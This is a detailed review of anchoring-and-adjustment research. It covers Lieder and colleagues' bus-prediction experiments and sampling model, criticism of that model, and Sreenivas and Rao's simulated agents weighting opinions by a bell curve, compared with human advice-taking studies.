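In the first experiment, participants read about someone who takes the same bus every morning. The first bus is due at, for example, 8:01 and the next at 8:21, but buses run late, and the passenger sometimes misses the first one. Participants saw ten examples of departure times and made five practice predictions. On each of the next 20 trials, they saw when the passenger reached the stop and clicked on a timeline to predict when the passenger would leave. They then saw the correct time and the points they had earned.

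Each participant did this under four sets of rules, which combined a cost of either 0 or 30 points per second of thinking with a cost of either 0 or 10 points per unit of error. Participants could earn at most 100 points per trial, and every 100 points were worth one cent. The researchers recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the timeline or the costs.

Participants predicted departures that were too late when the bus left nearly on time and too early when it was very late. On average, their predictions looked as if they had started from a delay of 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the correct time, a percentage the researchers call the relative adjustment. It averaged 50.7% when time was free and 31.0% when time was costly, and 31.6% when errors were free and 50.1% when errors were costly. Both effects were highly significant.

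The researchers acknowledged that participants' answers might only look as if they had started from an anchor, so they provided anchors in a second experiment. Before each prediction, participants said whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time, which was three minutes after either the first or the second bus was due. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 100 for a wrong one. The researchers recruited 60 people and excluded 17, nearly all for misunderstanding the task.

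The table shows the average relative adjustment in both experiments.

| | Experiment 1, errors free | Experiment 1, errors costly | Experiment 2, errors free | Experiment 2, errors costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% | 24.5% | 32.0% |

In the second experiment, the cost of time again reduced relative adjustment, from 37.2% to 28.2%, and the cost of errors again increased it. The paper's text reports this increase as 31.2% to 34.2%, but the averages in the table imply about 27% to 38%. On average, participants predicted a departure 12.1 minutes after the first bus was due with a high anchor and 10.0 minutes with a low one. Lieder and colleagues concluded that people adjust from both kinds of anchor and choose how far to adjust according to the costs of time and errors.

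### A bias without an anchor

Predictions can lean towards a middle value even if nobody starts there. The correct departure time in these experiments was drawn at random from the times that were possible once the passenger had arrived, so nobody could have predicted it exactly.

Suppose that on half of the mornings you can infer from the arrival time that the passenger will leave 0 or 10 minutes after the first bus is due, with equal chance. On the other mornings, the passenger will leave 10 or 20 minutes after it is due, again with equal chance. You sensibly predict 5 minutes in the first case and 15 in the second. When the true delay is 0, you are 5 minutes too high, and when it is 20, you are 5 minutes too low. When it is 10, your predictions average 10. By the researchers' method, you would appear to have started from an anchor of 10 minutes and adjusted 50% of the way, although you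 did neither.

Part of the bias in the bus experiments must come from this. It may explain why relative adjustment reached only 58% in the first experiment when errors were costly and time was free, even though the model predicts the most steps in that condition.

The anchor positions in the second experiment also indicate that, although the anchors influenced people, most of the lean towards the middle came from something else. If the buses in every version of the task ran 20 minutes apart, as in the example, the anchors were 3 and 23 minutes after the first bus was due, whereas the researchers estimated anchors of 9.7 and 12.7 minutes from people's predictions. If people had started from the anchors they were given and adjusted less than a third of the way, then for a true delay of 11 minutes they would have predicted about 5 minutes when given the low anchor and about 20 when given the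 high one. But the 20-minute difference between the anchors changed the average prediction by only two minutes.

The effects of the penalties for time and errors are harder to explain in this way, because someone who always makes the best prediction would show the same relative adjustment under all four sets of rules. People clearly put less effort into their predictions when time was penalised or errors were not, but they may have done so without taking fewer steps from an anchor. When time was penalised and errors were not, participants could earn the most by clicking anywhere immediately. If some did this on some trials, their predictions would have followed the true times less closely. Others may have relied on the usual delay because working out what the arrival time implied took longer, which would be weighted integration with a weight that depends on effort.

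In general, averages can't distinguish the sampling model from weighted integration. In the example with five values, the average estimate after two steps is exactly what you would get by giving the anchor a weight of 9/16 and your best guess of 3 a weight of 7/16. Each further step multiplies the anchor's weight by three quarters. The two accounts differ in how individual answers vary. Someone who calculates the weighted average will say about 4 every time, but under the sampling model more than a third of answers will be the anchor itself. Researchers could look for this cluster and test whether it shrinks when people take longer.

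Lieder and colleagues compared their model with alternatives, including Epley and Gilovich's, in a separate technical report and found strong support for rational adjustment in both experiments.

### Tests with other anchors and time limits

Röseler and colleagues doubt that the bus experiments measured anchoring, because the task differs so much from the usual anchoring tasks. In their own experiments, time limits had no effect. This seems to contradict the model, but people who planned only about ten quick steps may have finished them in time. The participants also received no reward for accuracy, so they had little reason to plan more.

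One of the four experiments gave a result that the model can't produce. The 290 included participants estimated distances between European cities by clicking on a line that showed the anchor. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. In the sampling model, people may adjust too little, but a higher anchor should never lower the average estimate. Röseler and colleagues suspect that the visual scale was responsible. They cite a 2022 study by Spicer and colleagues, also with visual scales, in which nearby values could push judgements away while distant values attracted them. But the bus task also used a timeline, and its anchors attracted predictions, so the scale can't fully explain the result.

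Very extreme anchors are another difficulty. If people take the same number of steps from every anchor, the bias should keep growing as the anchor becomes more extreme. In a 1989 experiment whose results the model reproduces, the experimenter made an anchor for each business student by adding 400 to the last three digits of the student's phone number. The students then estimated the year in which Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The correct year was 451, but their estimates rose steadily as the anchors increased from about 500 to 1300.

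But Yasseri and Reher found that the effect of an anchor on players' predictions grew and then shrank as the anchors became more extreme. The 2017 paper cites a 1994 study in which Chapman and Johnson found that raising an already unrealistic anchor strengthened the bias less than raising a realistic one by the same amount. Satisficing predicts that the effect levels off, because anyone who starts outside the believable range stops at its nearest edge. The sampling model can allow for this only if people replace absurd anchors with better starting points. Lieder and his co-authors think people sometimes do, and cite experiments in which implausible anchors had less influence. The model doesn't yet specify when people do this.

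The size of the steps is also an open question. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from a precise anchor than from a rounded one. The paper suggests that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale, so the same number of mental steps covers less distance. This would fit the sampling model well, but the researchers fit the model's step size to each experiment, and it doesn't depend on the anchor. People may also take a precise figure as a sign that whoever gave it knows the answer.

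*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* proposes a rival explanation in which people avoid answers that feel too extreme, and effort plays no part. In the sampling model, people accept or reject a value based only on how believable it is, so how big an adjustment feels should make no difference. The two ideas could be combined by assuming that the anchor makes distant values seem less believable, but then the bias would remain however many steps people took.

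### Is the bias rational?

Lieder and his co-authors suggest that the anchoring bias may not be a cognitive bias at all, since it results from a sensible trade-off between speed and accuracy. This conclusion depends on how people can use the information they have. In the example with five values, stopping after two steps is the best choice only for someone who has to sample. Someone who could look at all the weights together would answer 3 and have an expected error of 0.8, compared with 1.2 for someone who samples for ever.

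Lieder and colleagues' argument requires only that the brain improve an estimate by repeated steps, each of which helps less than the one before. They don't claim that it uses this particular algorithm, and they list several others with the same property. But some of those would leave a different bias, or no bias after very few steps, so the general argument explains why people stop early better than how biased their estimates should be when they do.

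People also need a way to know how many steps to take. To calculate the best number of steps in the example, you would need all the belief weights, and if you had those you could just answer 3. The model avoids this problem by assuming that people have adapted to the kinds of question they usually face. Critics of resource rationality ask how anyone could learn this, especially when those questions change. Lieder and colleagues leave the question of how the mind approximates the best number of steps to future work.

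Lieder and his co-authors argue that it can be reasonable to start from a number on a wheel of fortune, because in ordinary conversation a person who asks whether a quantity is above or below some number usually considers that number possible. They also note that participants in their own survey put Attila's defeat around the year 950, so most of the arbitrary anchors in the experiment that asked for this date were nearer to the truth than an unaided guess. They leave open whether people choose their anchors rationally.

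The bus experiments support the claim that people respond sensibly to costs, which is weaker than the claim that they respond optimally. Any theory in which thinking takes time predicts that people will be less accurate when the time cost is high. Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that, with only two levels of each cost, the experiments can't show whether people vary the number of steps gradually or switch between a quick way of answering and a careful one.

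Other critics point to errors that limited time and capacity don't seem to explain. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, although they expect larger things to weigh more. People who accept evidence against a belief they care about sometimes end up holding it more strongly. Limited resources can explain why someone adjusts a judgement too little, but not why they adjust it in the wrong direction. Lieder and Griffiths have since described resource rationality as a method for working out how the mind operates, not as a claim that people are always resource-rational.

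### From numbers to other people's minds

All of these simulations and experiments concern numbers. Lieder and colleagues suggest that the same process may also occur in social judgement, citing Epley and colleagues' work on perspective taking, but they did not test this. To apply the model to egocentric bias, researchers would take a person's own view as the anchor and measure that person's beliefs about someone else's view, as the 2017 paper measured beliefs about quantities.

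The nearest evidence on time pressure comes from a 2019 study by Yik and colleagues that Röseler and colleagues describe. Participants judged how characters in stories felt, and verbal anchors had more influence on those who had to finish within a fixed time. Yik and colleagues had not preregistered the study. Röseler's team planned their last experiment to detect an effect of that size with numerical anchors, and found no effect.

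The sampling model could resolve one puzzle in the experiments with sarcastic e-mails. To explain why hurried students gave estimates outside the plausible range, Epley and colleagues had to assume that hurry lowers people's standards. In the sampling model, hurried people take fewer steps and can end on an implausible value. But satisficing predicts that unhurried estimates will fall at the edge of the plausible range, where the students' averages were, and the sampling model gives no particular reason to expect this.

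The model also affects how to interpret the brain scans. Tamir and Mitchell assumed that a larger difference between a person's own answer and their answer for a stranger meant more steps. If people take a set number of steps, a large difference needs no more of them than a small one. Two steps from 5 may lead to 3, or leave you at 5 if you reject both adjustments, and either outcome takes the same time. Response times and brain activity would rise with the difference only if people took more steps on some questions than on others, for example because they cared more about getting those answers right. Satisficing therefore explains the slower answers that Tamir and Mitchell found in 2013 more easily than the sampling model does.

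## Weighing others' opinions around one's own: the simulated agents of Sreenivas and Rao

In the sampling model, people draw possible adjustments from a symmetric distribution initially centred on the anchor. Sreenivas and Rao (2019), in *Egocentric Bias and Doubt in Cognitive Agents*, also centre a symmetric distribution on a person's own view, citing Lieder and colleagues as a precedent. They instead use it to set how much weight a simulated individual, or agent, gives to opinions it has heard from others.

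Sreenivas and Rao also use "egocentric bias" in a different sense, to mean relying too heavily on one's own opinion when several are available. Psychologists who study advice call this egocentric discounting. Someone can do it while knowing exactly what other people think, and the simulated agents never have to guess, because their friends tell them their opinions.

### A game with advice

The agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent chooses a level of cooperation from 0 (defecting) to 1 (cooperating fully). Two agents who cooperate fully earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If one defects while the other cooperates fully, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. In general, an agent that cooperates at level *a* with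 a partner at level *b* earns 1 + 4*b* − *a* − *ab*.

The simulation pairs agents at random, many times over. An agent chooses its level of cooperation like this:

1. It averages how much the partner cooperated with it in their last few meetings. This average is its own opinion of the partner.
2. It collects its friends' opinions of the same partner and averages them with its own, using weights from a bell curve centred on its own opinion.
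3. It mixes the result with the view of its faction, which is the plain average of all the members' opinions, and cooperates at that level.
4. After the round, it lowers its doubt about the partner by a fixed amount if the partner cooperated enough to satisfy it. Otherwise it raises its doubt by the same amount.

The weight of each opinion is

weight = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(opinion − own opinion)² / 2σ²)

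where σ, the width of the curve, is the agent's doubt about the partner divided by its base egocentricity. Base egocentricity is a fixed trait, and doubt starts at 1. A very egocentric agent has a narrow curve and nearly disregards distant opinions. As its doubt grows, the curve flattens and it treats all opinions more equally.

### A bell curve instead of an interval

Sreenivas and Rao designed the curve to replace bounded confidence, a common assumption in simulations of how opinions spread. As *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) explains, an agent in Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version gives equal weight to its own opinion and every opinion within a fixed distance of it, and none to the rest. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, opinions in such models gather over time into clusters, which merge into a consensus if that distance is large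 enough and otherwise stay apart.

Suppose an agent's own opinion of a partner is 0.6, and its two friends' opinions are 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows each opinion's share of the total weight under different rules, and the resulting average.

| Rule | Own opinion (0.6) | Friend (0.5) | Friend (0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.667 |
| Bounded confidence, interval 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.550 |
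| Bell curve, width 0.1 | 62% | 37% | 1% | 0.565 |
| Bell curve, width 0.2 | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.604 |
| Bell curve, width 0.4 | 37% | 36% | 28% | 0.648 |

Sreenivas and Rao find bounded confidence too rigid. If the second friend's opinion were 0.79 instead of 0.9, it would count fully and the average would be 0.63, but at 0.81 it would be ignored and the average would drop to 0.55. Weighting opinions by a bell curve of width 0.2 gives an average of about 0.613 in both cases.

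A more egocentric agent doesn't always end up closer to its own opinion. In the example, the agent with a width of 0.1 ends up further from 0.6 than the agent with a width of 0.2, because it gives almost no weight to the friend at 0.9, whose opinion would otherwise offset that of the friend at 0.5.

In 2004, *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* had already proposed a "smooth bounded confidence" model, in which each agent weights others' opinions by a bell curve as wide as its own uncertainty. In 2019, Sreenivas and Rao added a link between the width of the curve and how well an agent's earlier interactions had gone. *Emergence of polarization in a sigmoidal bounded-confidence model of opinion dynamics* (2022) replaced the sharp edge of the interval with an S-shaped slope of adjustable steepness.

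### Errors in the equations

The percentages in the table assume that the agent divides each weight by the sum of the weights. The equations and pseudocode in the paper leave this step out. With a width of 0.2, the printed weights are 1.99 for the agent's own opinion, 1.76 for the friend at 0.5 and 0.65 for the friend at 0.9, so the result is

1.99 × 0.6 + 1.76 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ 2.66

on a scale that ends at 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 4.40, gives 0.604.

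Omitting the division also reverses the effect of doubt in this example. With widths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the printed formula gives 3.64, 2.66 and 1.76, so an agent would cooperate less as its doubt grew. With the division, the agent cooperates more as its doubt grows, because it gives more weight to the opinion of the friend who thinks well of the partner.

The rule for updating doubt, on the other hand, is correct. Both the equation and the pseudocode lower doubt when the partner's cooperation exceeds the agent's threshold. One sentence can easily make the rule seem reversed, because it says that doubt is "incremented or decremented" depending on whether the agent is "satisfied or dissatisfied", listing the pairs in opposite orders. In the web version, the "greater than" sign in the pseudocode also appears as an upside-down question mark.

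The paper says that doubt always stays above zero, but the rule's pseudocode doesn't ensure this. If each success lowers doubt by 0.1, ten successes in a row with the same partner reduce it to zero, and the formula for the weights then divides by zero.

A more serious problem is that an agent's doubt depends on whether it liked the outcome, not on whether its opinion was right. Suppose an agent expects a partner to cooperate at 0.2, and the partner does. The threshold for satisfaction is at least 0.5, so the round counts as a failure, and the agent trusts its own opinion of this partner less even though that opinion was accurate. *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* (2023) also lets openness vary, and its rule doesn't depend on accuracy either. The interval between two agents widens if their opinions are close enough and narrows if they are not.

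### What the simulated payoffs can show

To test the effect of egocentricity, Sreenivas and Rao simulated 500 agents and five factions. A third of the agents, the "partisans", followed the steps above. Another third relied only on their own record of satisfactory rounds with each partner. The rest defected when they first met a partner and afterwards copied that partner's previous move, a strategy called suspicious tit-for-tat.

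The researchers varied base egocentricity from 1 to 10, which gives the weighting curve starting widths from 1 down to 0.1. At a width of 1, even an opinion at the other end of the scale gets 61% as much weight as the agent's own. At 0.1, an opinion 0.3 away gets about 1% as much.

Average payoffs were highest at an intermediate level of egocentricity. Sreenivas and Rao say this agrees with the conventional wisdom that neither overconfidence nor low self-esteem is beneficial. But the vertical axis of their graph runs only from 47,050 to 47,400 points, so average payoffs at the best and worst levels differed by less than 1%. The paper doesn't report how much payoffs varied between runs of the same simulation, so the peak could be partly due to chance.

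Egocentricity may also have had little effect on what agents did. If they relied mainly on their faction's view, the bell curve would hardly have affected them, and the paper doesn't report how much weight they gave to that view. Nor does it report whether the program divided by the sum of the weights, though it probably did. With the formula as printed, partisans would often have cooperated at the maximum or beyond it. If the program had capped their cooperation at 1, they would have earned about 3 points a round from each other and from tit-for-tat agents, who copy them, but they averaged about 1.9 points.

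Partisans still did better than the other two types, which averaged roughly 1.7 and 1.35 points. They probably did better because they could learn about a partner from the whole faction. Friends always cooperated fully with each other, but by a rough calculation they met in fewer than 2% of rounds.

The simulations can show which rules earn more in this game against these opponents. They can't show that people weigh opinions with a bell curve, since nobody compared the agents with people, or that moderate egocentricity is good for people, since the best level depends on how useful other people's opinions are. For example, a tit-for-tat partner's next move depends on how the agent itself last behaved, so the agent's own experience is better evidence than a friend's, and giving it extra weight is sensible rather than biased.

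Simulations can also show which habits would spread. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, a thesis chapter, agents pass their egocentric weighting to their offspring with occasional small mutations, and the population can evolve towards discounting advice or away from it, for example when some advice is misleading. This could help explain why people discount advice, but not how they do it.

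### Two symmetric distributions

Sreenivas and Rao write that their use of a symmetric distribution "is a manifestation of the anchoring-and-adjustment heuristic". They add that this heuristic has a neurological basis and that the same type of distribution appears in Lieder and colleagues' work on the anchoring bias.

Sreenivas and Rao cite Tamir and Mitchell's brain scans of people guessing a stranger's preferences as the neurological basis for their model. The scans revealed a neural correlate of one kind of judgement, but participants didn't receive advice or average opinions. For the heuristic itself, Sreenivas and Rao cite a 2011 literature review by Adrian Furnham and Hua Chu Boo, along with Tversky and Kahneman's original paper. These two sources support the claim that anchoring exists, but insufficient adjustment doesn't imply a bell curve or any other way of weighting opinions.

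The comparison with Lieder and colleagues rests on a similarity of shape. The table shows how the two distributions differ.

| | Sreenivas and Rao | Lieder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | The agent's own opinion | The anchor at first, then the current estimate |
| What it covers | Opinions the agent has already heard | Adjustments that may come to mind |
| What its height means | The weight of an opinion in the average | The chance of considering an adjustment |
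| Number of steps | One calculation | Several, one after another |
| When the bias disappears | When the curve is flat | When the person has taken enough steps |

The sampling model uses a symmetric distribution that doesn't favour any answer, and its bias comes from stopping early. In Sreenivas and Rao's model, the bias comes from the curve itself, which gives more weight to opinions near the agent's own. An agent with no friends and no faction would act on its own opinion, and only further meetings with the partner could change that opinion. A person in the sampling model, however, can move away from an anchor just by thinking.

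The bell curve is a form of weighted integration, the main rival to serial adjustment, and time plays no part in it. The model therefore doesn't predict that hurried people will be more egocentric, and evidence for it would not support the claim that people adjust in steps.

### How people weigh advice

Psychologists have measured how people use advice, so we can check whether the weights follow a bell curve. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students in Israel for the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them another student's estimate for each and let them revise their answers. Suppose you think the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an adviser says 1830. If you change your answer to 1885, you move 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.27.

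The students gave advice this same average weight, 0.27. Their advisers were about as accurate as they were, and with hindsight the best weight would have been 0.44 on average. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had reported the same kind of discounting. Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Raising the weight of every piece of advice by 0.17 would have reduced the students' errors by only 3% to 6%.

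In two further studies, with 48 and 76 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's own estimate. The table shows the average weights, grouped by how accurate the students' first estimates were.

| | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, more accurate students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Study 2, less accurate students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Study 3, more accurate students | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
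| Study 3, less accurate students | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The better-informed students gave less weight to advice far from their own opinions, as the curve predicts. In the second study, the less accurate students weighted advice about equally at every distance. This pattern resembles a flat curve and supports the idea that doubt widens the curve.

But the bell curve doesn't fit the students' weights well. For an agent with one friend, the friend's weight lies between zero and one half, and it approaches one half as the two opinions get closer. In the second study, the near, intermediate and far advice was on average 24, 50 and 94 years from the student's estimate. By a rough calculation, a curve wide enough to give the far advice a weight of 0.17 would give the near advice 0.47 and the intermediate advice 0.39. The more accurate students gave the near and intermediate advice only 0.33 and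 0.27.

The curve fails here because it leaves out egocentric discounting. An agent's own opinion gets the highest weight only because it lies at the centre, and a friend's identical opinion gets the same weight. The students gave less weight to advice partly because it was someone else's, even when it was close to their own view.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, point out that three broad categories of distance could hide the true shape of the relationship between distance and the use of advice. In six experiments, they varied the distance in small steps, in some experiments from 5% to 150% of the person's own estimate. In the first experiment, 27 students estimated 60 distances between European capitals and saw advice that the computer had calculated from their own answers.

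People gave very close advice little weight, and in the first experiment they ignored the closest advice about 80% of the time. Across all six experiments, the weight rose with distance until the advice was about 64% away from the person's own estimate, then fell slightly, though the fall was not statistically significant in the combined data. A bell curve centred on one's own opinion would instead give the closest advice the most weight.

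That mismatch matters less than it seems, because if advice is only 2% from your estimate, ignoring it or meeting it halfway leads to nearly the same answer. Close advice also made people more confident in their original answer.

The curve fits the results for distant advice less well. An agent with one friend would move furthest when the friend's opinion was about 1.2 widths from its own, and would hardly move for very distant opinions. But in the experiments, people moved further as the advice became more distant, with no sign of a reversal even at the greatest distances.

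The weights also depend on the direction of the advice. In Yaniv's third study, half of the advice pointed towards the correct date and half away from it. The more accurate students gave helpful advice weights of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.27 as the distance increased, and unhelpful advice 0.29, 0.23 and 0.18. They probably knew things that made some dates more believable than others, even if their first estimate was wrong. Unlike a curve that depends only on distance, the sampling model allows for this, because a person is more likely to accept a move towards values they find believable.

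Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, found a different asymmetry when 216 students estimated large quantities in groups of 12. The students trusted estimates above their own more than estimates below it. This is useful because people tend to underestimate large quantities.

The number of advisers affects people less than it affects the agents. An agent gives its own opinion 62% of the weight when it has one friend whose opinion is one width away, and 29% when it has four friends at that distance. But Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that people with an opinion of their own give others' opinions about the same total weight however many there are, which makes their answers less accurate than they could be.

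People also learn whose advice to trust. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers gain a reputation quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they gain it. Sreenivas and Rao's agents don't learn which friends were right, because their doubt is about the partner in the game. A success and a failure change that doubt by the same amount.

In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) review studies of advice and social learning. They conclude that discounting information from others is widespread, but that no single explanation fully accounts for it.

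### Models with a lasting pull towards one's first opinion

Some other simulations contain something closer to an anchor. In the model of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, each person mixes the opinions around them with the opinion they held at the start, and does so again in every round:

new opinion = *s* × initial opinion + (1 − *s*) × average of others' current opinions

The number *s* is the person's attachment to their first opinion. Someone with an *s* of 1 never changes. If your initial opinion is 0.6, the others' opinions keep averaging 0.7 and *s* is one half, you move to 0.65 and stay there. If you moved halfway from your current opinion each time, you would go to 0.65, then 0.675, and get closer and closer to 0.7. Sreenivas and Rao's agents have no lasting anchor, because they recalculate their own opinion from their most recent meetings with the partner. Friedkin and Johnsen's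 rule is also a weighted average, so even this pull towards a starting point doesn't require serial adjustment.

The shape of the weighting curve may matter less than whether people respond to others at all. In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) fitted several influence curves to 15 data sets, including controlled experiments, in which people's opinions could change. The curves included bounded confidence, a smoothed version of it and a straight-line rule that gives opinions the same weight at any distance. They then allowed for the possibility that people attend to only one of the opinions around them and may ignore even that one, which researchers usually can't observe. This improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 data sets, typically by far more than a better choice of curve did.

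They also note that in many controlled experiments most people keep their opinion. Some apparent evidence for bounded confidence may therefore come from people who were sure of themselves, however far away the other opinion was. If so, Sreenivas and Rao were right to include doubt, but people's doubt may mainly affect whether they change their mind at all.
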